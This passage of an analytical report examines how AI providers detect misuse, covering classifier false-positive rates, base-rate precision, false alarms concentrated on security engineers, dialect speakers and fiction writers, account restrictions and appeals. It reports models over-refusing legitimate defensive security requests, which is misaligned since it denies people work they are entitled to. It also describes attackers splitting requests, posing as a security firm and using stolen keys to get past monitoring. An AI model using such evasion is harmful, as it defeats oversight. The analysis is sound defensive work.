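The average is 13.8% for someone who asks equal numbers of each. A provider that attracts more chemists would see more false alarms even if its classifiers stayed the same. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false alarms, so part of the problem was the classifiers' limited ability to interpret difficult science.

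### What providers have found in their own traffic

Providers can test detectors on the users they will monitor. In an early example, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) grouped Claude conversations by subject, and a model rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), so the groups where they disagreed were likely places to find errors.

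The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a résumé or job application, possibly because these documents contain personal information and Anthropic bans the tracking of individuals. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security or networks, and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of how much damage their characters could do in combat.

The same classifiers also missed content they were supposed to catch, flagging only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. A higher threshold might have avoided flagging the Dungeons & Dragons players, but it would also have missed more of that role-play. The results show where errors occurred but not how common they were, because Tamkin and colleagues give no overall false-positive rate and treated the model's ratings as correct. They also report that Anthropic did not ban accounts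 automatically based on these groups alone, because a suspicious group might include harmless users.

Newer figures from Anthropic show how much a second check can reduce the share of traffic flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a system in which a monitor that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the monitor passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 5 in every 10,000.

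Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. That is much lower than the 1.20% in Corll's test, but it is a rate per query rather than per conversation. If refusals were random, a person who sent 1,000 queries would still have a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

Anthropic later deliberately accepted far more false alarms. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers sent risky requests about biology, chemistry or hacking to a less capable model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company initially blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many would be harmless, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In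 August it introduced a narrower classifier that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in testing.

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution and calls these a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for earlier models, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. A false-positive rate therefore partly reflects how much inconvenience a provider will accept to avoid a rare disaster, and a high rate doesn't always mean the classifier is poor.

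Hiding a safeguard from users can reduce false alarms, but it can also make them harder to count. Anthropic initially hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said it could target hidden ones narrowly, with very few false positives. The company apologized and made the safeguards visible, calling its original decision "the wrong tradeoff". A provider that relied on complaints to count false alarms would miss those from a hidden safeguard, because users can't report a mistake they can't see.

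Most of these production figures concern single requests that the system refused or sent to another model. They don't show how often a provider wrongly judges a person's overall behavior to be suspicious.

### Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Corll's precision of 81.5% came from a test set in which attacks were far more common than misuse probably is in ordinary use. To find the precision at other base rates, let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

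precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With Corll's recall of 90.8% and false-positive rate of 1.20%, a million conversations would produce these flags:

| Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 72,640 | 11,040 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,080 | 11,880 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | 11,988 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 11,999 | 0.8% |

The number of correct flags falls, but the number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all the conversations are harmless in every row except the first. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the roughly 12,000 false ones would take 1,000 hours, whether there were 908 harmful conversations to find or 91.

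No one outside the providers knows the real rate of misuse, and even providers can count only the misuse they find. The Claude study by Shao and colleagues suggests that adversarial intent slowed about 0.3% of conversations. At that rate, precision would be about 19%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%. Even at that favorable rate, none of the models it tested caught at least three quarters of the unethical cases while keeping precision at 70% or more.

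At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Corll's detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, or one-thirteenth of the measured rate, for half of its flags to be correct. At 1 in 10,000, it would need a rate of about 0.009%.

It is easier to raise precision by adding a second check than by perfecting the first. Suppose a more careful model examined every flagged conversation, kept 90% of the correct flags and dismissed 99% of the false ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 817 correct and 120 false flags would remain, and precision would rise from 7% to 87%. At 1 in 10,000, precision would reach only about 41%. The calculation assumes that the second model doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If both mistake fantasy games for jailbreaks, the second will keep many of the first one's false flags.

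### Repeated errors fall on the same people

At Corll's rate of 1.20% per conversation, and if the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless person gets at least one flag in 50 conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁰ ≈ 45%.

In another test, *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that false alarms add up in a similar way for agents. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs. Since one flagged output was enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, flagged nearly the same share of outputs, 29.5%, but would have stopped only 59.8% of tasks. The gap could be due to chance. It would also arise if PIGuard's false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks, because a second false alarm can't stop a task that has already stopped.

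False alarms are probably also concentrated among certain users. Corll's false alarms came largely from role-play and fiction, and a small minority of WildChat's fiction users produced most of its fiction conversations. Similarly, someone looking for work may revise a résumé many times, and each version contains the same kind of personal information.

An invented example shows what clustering does. Suppose 10% of harmless users have a hobby that sets off the detector in 9.3% of their conversations, while everyone else has a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The average is still 1.20%. After 50 conversations each, the results would be:

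| Harmless users who get | Errors independent | Errors clustered |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 45% | 22% |
| At least three flags | 2.2% | 8.6% |

When flags cluster in the same people, half as many harmless people get any flag, but nearly four times as many get three or more. A provider might require three flags before acting, believing that accidental flags rarely repeat. In this example, that rule would catch about 86% of people with the hobby and almost no one else.

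Clustered errors would make a list of suspicious users less precise, but they would not change the precision of individual flags, which depends only on the average rates. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is a misuser and every misuser gets at least three flags. If errors were independent, about 4% of users with three or more flags would be misusers. With clustering, only about 1% would be.

Alfano and colleagues' results suggest that errors cluster within conversations as well. At the 5% setting, their monitor flagged 0.80% of the passages in harmless test conversations. Their totals imply that these conversations averaged about 13 passages, so the monitor would have flagged roughly 10% of the conversations if errors were independent. It flagged 5.44% of them, with about two flagged passages in each flagged conversation. Differences in length explain some of this, since a conversation with 100 passages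 has more chances for repeated errors than one with five. The rest probably comes from topics that repeatedly trigger the monitor.

### Do many weak flags add up to strong evidence?

Assumption 6 is right in principle, but it fails when the signs share an innocent cause. In the fantasy-game example, the second request to play a character pushes the score over the threshold, even though it is only more evidence that the user is playing a game.

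The invented users show how much clustering weakens repeated flags as evidence of misuse. If every misuser gets at least three flags and errors are independent, three flags are about 45 times as common among misusers as among harmless people. With clustering, they are about 12 times as common, which is still strong evidence. Among people already known to have the hobby, they are only 1.2 times as common and so almost meaningless, because 86% of harmless people with that hobby get three flags too.

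Mishra and colleagues tested more directly whether different signs of misuse work well together. They used the weighted sum of three signs described under Assumption 6 to try to separate attacks from their harmless twins. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing topic drift from the sum raised this to 67%, and removing the trend in refusals made no difference. Catching 90% of the attacks with the full sum would have meant flagging two-thirds of the harmless conversations.

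The weighted sum's performance varied widely by type of attack. It was nearly perfect when the attacker split a harmful request into pieces or gradually wore down the model's refusals, but it failed when the attacker gathered information about a person. The harmless versions of those conversations were about public figures such as Marie Curie and contained many names and places, which the detector counted as sensitive information. It therefore usually gave these harmless conversations higher scores than attempts to build a profile of a private individual.

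GPT-4o-mini separated all the attacks from the harmless conversations when it read the full text. The conversations were artificial, and real ones would be harder to separate. But the result shows that the text contained enough information to tell the two apart, and that the weighted sum lost much of it by reducing each conversation to three numbers.

Giving a detector more of the conversation doesn't always help. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector in the study by Sheta and colleagues worked best when it scored each message separately, and worst when it scored all or most of the user's messages together. The researchers think the ordinary messages made the suspicious ones harder to detect. On Qwen2.5-7B, scoring everything together worked best, but it was still only slightly better than guessing. A provider therefore can't assume that a way of combining messages that works on one model will work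 on another.

Some evidence favors Assumption 6. Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 21.0% of the passages labeled harmless in conversations that also contained a harmful passage, 26 times the rate in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read some of these passages, many appeared harmful, so the labels were probably wrong. Repeated flags from this monitor are therefore a reason to look more closely at a conversation. But each flag depends on what the user and the model wrote and did, so it is much stronger evidence than a change of subject or a reworded request.

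The behavioral signs in the other assumptions are more likely to share an innocent cause. A single bug may produce five of them if a programmer spends all afternoon with a chatbot, repeats the same instruction, swears at the model, argues with a mistaken refusal, and finally gives up and asks about dinner. None of these tests measures how often such signs occur together in the same harmless users after adjusting for how much each person uses the chatbot, so the size of the overlap is unknown. Until a provider measures it, treating these flags as independent would overstate the case against its heaviest users.

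## Who is flagged wrongly, and what happens to them?

The best evidence of extra false alarms concerns security professionals and speakers of some dialects. It comes from refusals and content filters, because there appear to be no public figures on wrongful account-level flags by profession, language or any other group. The evidence that novelists, heavy users, people who share an account and people in distress also face extra false alarms is mostly inference. A harmless person who is flagged can face anything from a short delay to a ban or a visit from the police.

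### Security professionals and biologists

People who defend computer networks have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too vague to use. The rate was 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

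The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%.

When students mentioned that they had permission, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% of other requests. People may mention permission mainly when a request is sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues removed these phrases, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. But they seem to have reworded only the refused prompts, so some of that drop could be chance. Newer models may also respond better to explanations, as they did in simulations by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues.

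False alarms recently increased for biologists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested the model with its safeguards switched on. GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%.

These studies count refused requests, not flagged people. But a detector that counts risky-looking requests per account would also mistake harmless requests for risky ones, and those mistakes would add up within each account.

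### Dialects and less common languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two recent models built to screen text. Each had to separate hateful sentences from harmless ones that looked similar, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used with affection. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker.

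More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but were still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened.

A low false-positive rate can hide a filter's poor performance in a language. A filter that can barely process a language may flag almost nothing written in it, so its speakers get few false alarms but also little protection. Sabadin and colleagues found that when researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated.

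The best-documented bias against a dialect is in English. Sabadin and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the training data. They called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect.

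*Not Safe for All* (2026) found a similar penalty in safety filters for image generators. One filter, PromptGuard, over-blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard American English. Another method, SLD, over-blocked only 0.6%, slightly less than in standard American English. The penalty depends on how the filter works, so a provider can avoid much of it.

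All of these tests used short texts, and none measured how detectors judge a chatbot user's behavior over time. No public study appears to have measured false flags among people who write in a second language. They might reword their requests more often because the chatbot misunderstands them, which would look like probing under Assumption 2. But current chatbots handle imperfect English well, so the effect could be small.

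### Fiction writers, heavy users and people who share an account

No study here compares error rates for novelists with those for other users. The main evidence about fiction writers is that Corll's false alarms came largely from role-play and fiction. They may also look coordinated when they aren't. Tamkin and colleagues describe a group of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic investigated and banned them for coordinated abuse, although it generally doesn't ban an account for a single violation of its rule against explicit content. The investigation matters because identical prompts alone, like copied jailbreak templates, aren't enough to establish whether accounts have a common owner.

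Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly restricted whenever a provider counts flags instead of measuring what share of a person's requests are flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless security questions, independently, and five flags in a week trigger a restriction. Someone who asks 50 such questions that week will almost never reach five flags, but someone who asks 1,000 has a 97% chance. A limit on the share of flagged requests would remove this disadvantage, but someone misusing the chatbot could then hide harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones.

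No public figures exist on how often people who share an account or network address are restricted when another is flagged. The clearest documented risk is to businesses, since one customer's requests can cause everyone else using the same product to lose access.

### People in distress

Frightened or furious people may write about violence they don't intend to commit. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), automated systems flag such conversations and trained staff then read them in context. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method or a time.

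OpenAI treats a risk of self-harm differently. ChatGPT offers crisis resources and encourages the person to contact a professional or someone they trust. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent in rare cases of possible acute distress, after human review.

There appear to be no published error rates for any of these decisions. People in distress may be flagged wrongly more often, because their words can resemble threats or plans. The right response to a doubtful case depends on the action being considered. Showing someone a helpline number unnecessarily does little harm, but an unnecessary police visit could frighten someone who is already unwell and discourage them from confiding in anyone again.

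### One engineer under OpenAI's changing rules

Under OpenAI's rules, a false alarm can spread from one request to a whole account or company. Take an invented case: Dana is a security engineer who looks for weaknesses in her own company's hospital software. Each stage of her case has a date because the rules changed repeatedly during 2026.

In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, and warned that its monitors might affect legitimate security work. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post dated April 30, 2026, OpenAI sent flagged Codex requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests to that model until the user obtained verified access or the restriction ended.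 Users had reported dozens of false alarms.

In late June, Dana asks Codex to trace how an attacker could reach patient records. She sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks. According to an undated help page copied at the time, the notice doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. But if OpenAI's systems classify a high volume of her recent requests as risky, they may check every request she sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, even one about a birthday party. After GPT-5.6 became available in ChatGPT, her activity in Codex could also affect her requests in ChatGPT.

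Dana can wait for each check or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them. Her job consists of work that looks risky, so the checks might end sooner if she took a week off than if she kept working carefully.

If OpenAI blocks an answer, the help page suggests that she narrow the request, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details. If she follows this sensible advice, a detector built on Assumption 2 could mistake her revised request for probing.

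OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, updated around July 30, no longer mentions checks on a whole account, but that doesn't prove OpenAI had stopped them. OpenAI's September 3 system card describes account-level measures that include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of some capabilities, suspension and bans. GPT-6 Astra also refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so Dana could get more refusals because of earlier false alarms.

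In August, Dana applies for verified access through OpenAI's Daybreak program and fails the identity check. According to OpenAI's help page that month, she can't retry or appeal. By about November 19, OpenAI allows another attempt if the verification screen offers one, but support staff still can't override the result.

By November, Dana's company is using OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model, to run a security assistant for 400 customers. One customer sends a burst of requests that look suspicious. The consequences depend on whether the company sends a "safety identifier", a code that distinguishes each end user.

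According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an undated page copied in November, the company may temporarily revoke the whole organization's access to the affected models if there are no identifiers. If there are identifiers, it may cut off only the suspicious customer, after human review and warnings. Dana can ask OpenAI support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

A biologist in the same position could be worse off. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, also undated and copied in November, says OpenAI can block an individual identifier for a "high confidence" violation. These blocks currently apply to risky biology or chemistry activity, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. If the company sending the requests includes no identifiers and its requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, it gets errors and a warning email, and usually has about seven days before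 it loses access.

### What error rate could each response justify?

A mild response can be worthwhile even if most flags are wrong, but a severe one can't. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a misuser, *B* the harm that a response prevents when the flag is right, and *C* the harm it causes when the flag is wrong. The response does more good than harm if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

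Nobody has measured these harms, so the ratios in this table are only plausible guesses. They show how quickly the required precision rises.

| Response | What a harmless person loses | Assumed *C* ÷ *B* | Share of flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for a second check | A little time | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| Weaker model | Some quality | 1/50 | 2% |
| Human review | Privacy | 1/20 | 5% |
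| Blocked answer | Help with that task | 1/10 | 9% |
| Suspension | A tool they may need for work | 4 | 80% |
| Report to police, no immediate danger | Privacy, perhaps reputation or liberty | 20 | 95% |
| Report to police, apparent threat to life | The same | 1/4 | 20% |

If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, about 7% of the flags from Corll's detector would be correct. With these ratios, that is enough to justify a delay, a weaker model or human review, but not a blocked answer or a suspension. The 7% is also an average. If a detector with the same recall flagged 12% of harmless conversations among security engineers, roughly the refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found, fewer than 1% of the flags in that group would be correct, which would justify only a delay.

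Mild responses become a burden when they repeat. A 20-second check on each of 200 requests a day adds up to more than an hour. Providers should therefore limit both how many people get account-level checks and how long each person stays subject to them.

Switching users to a weaker model does more damage if they don't know about it. In the spring system, Codex displayed a notice and the API recorded the model's name, so an engineer could at least give a poor answer less weight. Without that information, a missed flaw in hospital software could do far more harm than a refusal.

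Blocking does more harm when an AI agent is working alone. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused request or do the work by hand, but an agent may fail silently and leave a system exposed. OpenAI's monitor for its agents' own mistakes creates a similar problem. According to OpenAI's September 2026 page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users can sometimes review a paused chat and continue, but a conversation stopped in the API can't resume.

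The harm a suspension does depends on how many of a person's accounts it affects. OpenAI may ban their other accounts too and try to stop them from opening new ones, so a short story wrongly flagged at home could end someone's access at work. That risk justifies human review before a suspension, despite the loss of privacy, though a reviewer may also misread a novelist's plot or a user's dialect.

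Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with known abuse material, and 13% came from a classifier for new material. Another 193 reports concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking, or an imminent risk to a child. A match with a known file is much stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern of conversation. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports proved mistaken.

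### Why providers accept some false alarms

Providers argue that a missed attack could cause far more harm than many unnecessary checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and warned that its systems might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

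OpenAI, like Anthropic, plans for attackers who split a harmful project across sessions and accounts. A system that judged only the current request would be fairer to Dana but would miss those attackers.

Whether stricter refusals are worthwhile depends on how rare misuse is. In SecureBio's test, the newer model refused 167 more of every 1,000 harmful requests and 37 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, that would be an excellent trade-off. If there were 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, the model would refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it stopped. That could still be worthwhile to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent something as minor as a rude poem.

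Campbell and colleagues object that attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders who follow their employer's rules can't. This objection is strong when a freely available model can do the same job, but weaker for the most advanced models, whose abilities attackers can't easily get elsewhere. A provider should therefore tolerate more false alarms where its model adds a dangerous ability than where it only repeats what is easy to find.

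### What verified access and appeals can repair

Verified access can remove many unnecessary refusals for people with a recognized profession. In OpenAI's September tests, GPT-6 Astra under standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a working demonstration of a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the first level of the verified access program, it completed 92%. Its completion rate for simulated attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

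Approved users didn't necessarily get that benefit. By about November 19, OpenAI was reserving reduced refusals on Astra for Daybreak Red, a higher level than Daybreak Blue. Blue users had standard safeguards on Astra but could get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Sol or Luna.

Individuals also need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. People under 18 can't join, and the program isn't available everywhere. The equivalent program for biology accepts organizations, so an independent researcher may be unable to join. These conditions make it harder for a criminal to pose as a defender, but they also exclude hobbyists and some students who have done nothing wrong.

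Approved users can also lose access. OpenAI removed some people's Daybreak Blue access after correcting an error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again without guaranteeing approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, an August 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user reported having approved access for more than a month, then being rejected after reapplying. A few complaints can't show how common this was.

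Verification does not help a fantasy writer, a speaker of African American English or a person having a terrible week, because they have no credential that would make their harmless messages look less suspicious. Only a better detector or a careful reviewer can help them.

Appeals are open to more people, but only after they have been banned. Banned users can appeal by logging in and completing a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Those banned under its usage policy can still export their data. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3%. The higher percentage could reflect more mistakes, more generous reviews or a change in who appealed.

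Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong. Users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. Many banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who expected to lose them, but some harmless users probably gave up or never learned that they could appeal. Some bans were also for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. Figures broken down by reason and language would show much more clearly who is banned by mistake.

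People who get delays, weaker answers or refusals often have no formal decision to appeal. Under OpenAI's June rules, a thumbs-down on a reply helped the company improve its systems but didn't immediately remove checks from the account. Someone whose harmless requests kept failing could contact support with the exact message, the time and a description of the task. A professional like Dana might do that, but a casual user would probably close the chat instead.

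## Which behavior does separate misuse from ordinary use?

The best behavioral sign of misuse in published cases is coordination between accounts that appear to be unrelated. Harmless groups coordinate too, so investigators usually need the content of the requests to learn what the coordination is for. Speed, volume and repetition mostly show that a program is sending the requests.

### Spam that no single conversation revealed

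In late September 2024, Anthropic identified a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues found it with Clio, their tool for grouping conversations. Clio uses a model to summarize each conversation, converts the summaries into vectors, groups those that lie close together, and uses a model to title each group. One large group consisted of requests from many different accounts for search keywords on the same topic.

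No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, since any shop might want keywords that help people find its website. A few authorized employees investigated the accounts, concluded that the accounts were coordinated to abuse the service, and removed them. The evidence was partly behavior, because many accounts acted alike, and partly content, because they shared one topic. A detector that checked each account separately could easily have missed the abuse.

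The only public confirmation comes from Anthropic itself. Tamkin and colleagues describe three groups of accounts that the company removed, but they don't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be harmless, so readers can't tell how often this kind of coordination is innocent. Even in 2024, grouping 100,000 conversations cost only about $49, so the main expense is probably the human review that follows.

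### Three later cases

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt from these campaigns tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless alone, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts' behavior showed that they were coordinated. Their likely purpose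 could be inferred from the content of the requests, which asked for material useful for training a model.

This case has the most outside support. Anthropic says other companies sometimes saw the same actors on their own services, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar accusations. On September 8, 2026, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about such campaigns. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' evidence, so these confirmations aren't fully independent.

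The second case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the attackers used groups of Claude Code agents to do 80–90% of the tactical work, at "physically impossible request rates". According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, they tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The law firm's summary repeats Anthropic's account, so it doesn't confirm the case independently. The speed of the requests showed that no person was typing them, and their content showed an attempt to enter other people's networks, although the attackers told Claude they were a security firm doing defensive tests.

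In the third case, most of the published evidence came from content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. The scammers mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages or write replies in the style of a lawyer, which many honest people do. But they also made fake attorney registration records and bar association membership cards, and told victims to pay fees in advance. The FBI and at least one law firm that the group had impersonated issued public warnings. OpenAI couldn't verify how much the victims lost.

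### The same prompts from many accounts

When thirty classmates paste the same homework question into thirty accounts the night before a deadline, they look much like a coordinated network. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives homework deadlines and company scripts as examples of harmless coordination, and tests how well a detector handles ordinary traffic.

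The study used English WildChat messages, one week at a time, and treated each hashed IP address as an account. It added 50 artificial accounts that together sent prompts from a training dataset, as a company copying a model might. The detector looked for groups of accounts whose topics, taken together, were unusual compared with the previous month's traffic. When the prompts were math problems, it caught the group in 93% of weeks, while detectors that judged accounts one by one caught it in at most 1%. In a final test on 17 later weeks, the group detector caught dataset-based campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

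However, the detector picked up coordination rather than copying. When Khilar simulated a harmless customer using 3 or 10 accounts to test how good a model was on a standard set of school math problems, it raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as for the campaigns it was meant to catch.

Khilar also shows that no better algorithm can fully solve this problem. Suppose a harmless group whose messages look exactly like the misusers' appears in a share *π* of weeks. A test that catches the misusers with probability *p* will then also flag the harmless group with probability *p*, which causes false alarms in at least *pπ* of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in no more than a share *α* of weeks, then

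*p* ≤ *α* / *π*.

If a harmless group of this kind appears in one week out of five and the limit on false alarms is 1%, the test can catch at most 5% of the campaigns. The provider needs information from outside the messages, such as evidence that all thirty accounts belong to pupils at one school. Copied jailbreak templates cause a similar problem among people who have never met.

### Speed and volume that only a program could reach

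Harmless programs can also send requests faster than anyone could type. A company's translation program is the closest match, and coding agents do it too. Such a rate is therefore informative mainly when one person is supposed to be typing in a chat window, where it suggests that the account is automated or that someone is reselling access to it.

A rule based on volume alone could even rank a harmless user as more suspicious than one spreading propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that supplied about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The recipe website that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat requested nearly twice that many translations.

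The prompts for the fake news sites also resembled those used in ordinary publishing software. Each specified the same data format, an exact length, and three or four links to other pages on the site. The articles were different because the network rewrote the same real news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency and concluded that the network's politics depended on who was paying.

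Coordinated changes over time are stronger evidence of misuse than speed alone, but they aren't conclusive either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts moved nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. An honest software company might also switch that fast. The timing was more useful for identifying who was responsible, because Anthropic could compare the activity with MiniMax's public product plans.

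### Linked sign-up and payment details

Shared details are good evidence that accounts belong together, but they reveal little about what the accounts are for. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, but so do those of a family with one credit card or of 300 employees whose company pays the bill. The link becomes suspicious when the people behind the accounts pose as unrelated customers or formed the group to get around a ban.

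Evidence from outside the chatbot can also help identify misuse. The 70 fake news sites looked independent, but their operator had registered the domains within about ten weeks, and investigators used the sites' shared hosting to connect them to a single operator account. An honest publisher with several local newspapers could have the same arrangement, but it would have no reason to hide who owned them.

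The public chat logs contain no payment or sign-up details, so outsiders can't measure how often harmless accounts have the same ones. A provider would need to check this on its own customers before treating shared details as a sign of misuse.

Account details can also identify the wrong person. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacker who used a stolen API key, the code that gives software access to a model, for about three weeks. Another campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In such cases, the activity appears under the key owner's name. A change from that customer's past behavior, the sign in Assumption 4, could help reveal the theft. The right response would be to disable the key and warn the owner, because a ban would punish the victim.

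### Requests that fit only one harmful aim

Of all harmless activities, an authorized security test is the hardest to distinguish from an attack. Both involve looking for weaknesses, getting into a system and seeing how far the access extends. Dana, the hypothetical security engineer, could send nearly the same requests as someone attacking her hospital. The difference is that Dana has permission, which a chat can't prove. Anthropic therefore has a verification program for people who do defensive work.

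Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They matched each account's actions to a standard catalog of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 and used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

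The type of activity was more informative. The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Part of this gap may come from the score itself, which counts how much the model contributed to the harm. The study also had no comparison group of harmless accounts. Lateral movement can help a provider decide which attackers to investigate first, but professional testers with permission to break into a network also practice it.

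Fraud can be easier to recognize, because a single request can be stronger evidence than hundreds of rewordings. An honest law firm might ask for a translation or a persuasive letter, but it has no use for a forged membership card. In another scam that OpenAI describes, the operators asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, which was how much they thought they could take in a final payment. A few people in these networks gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

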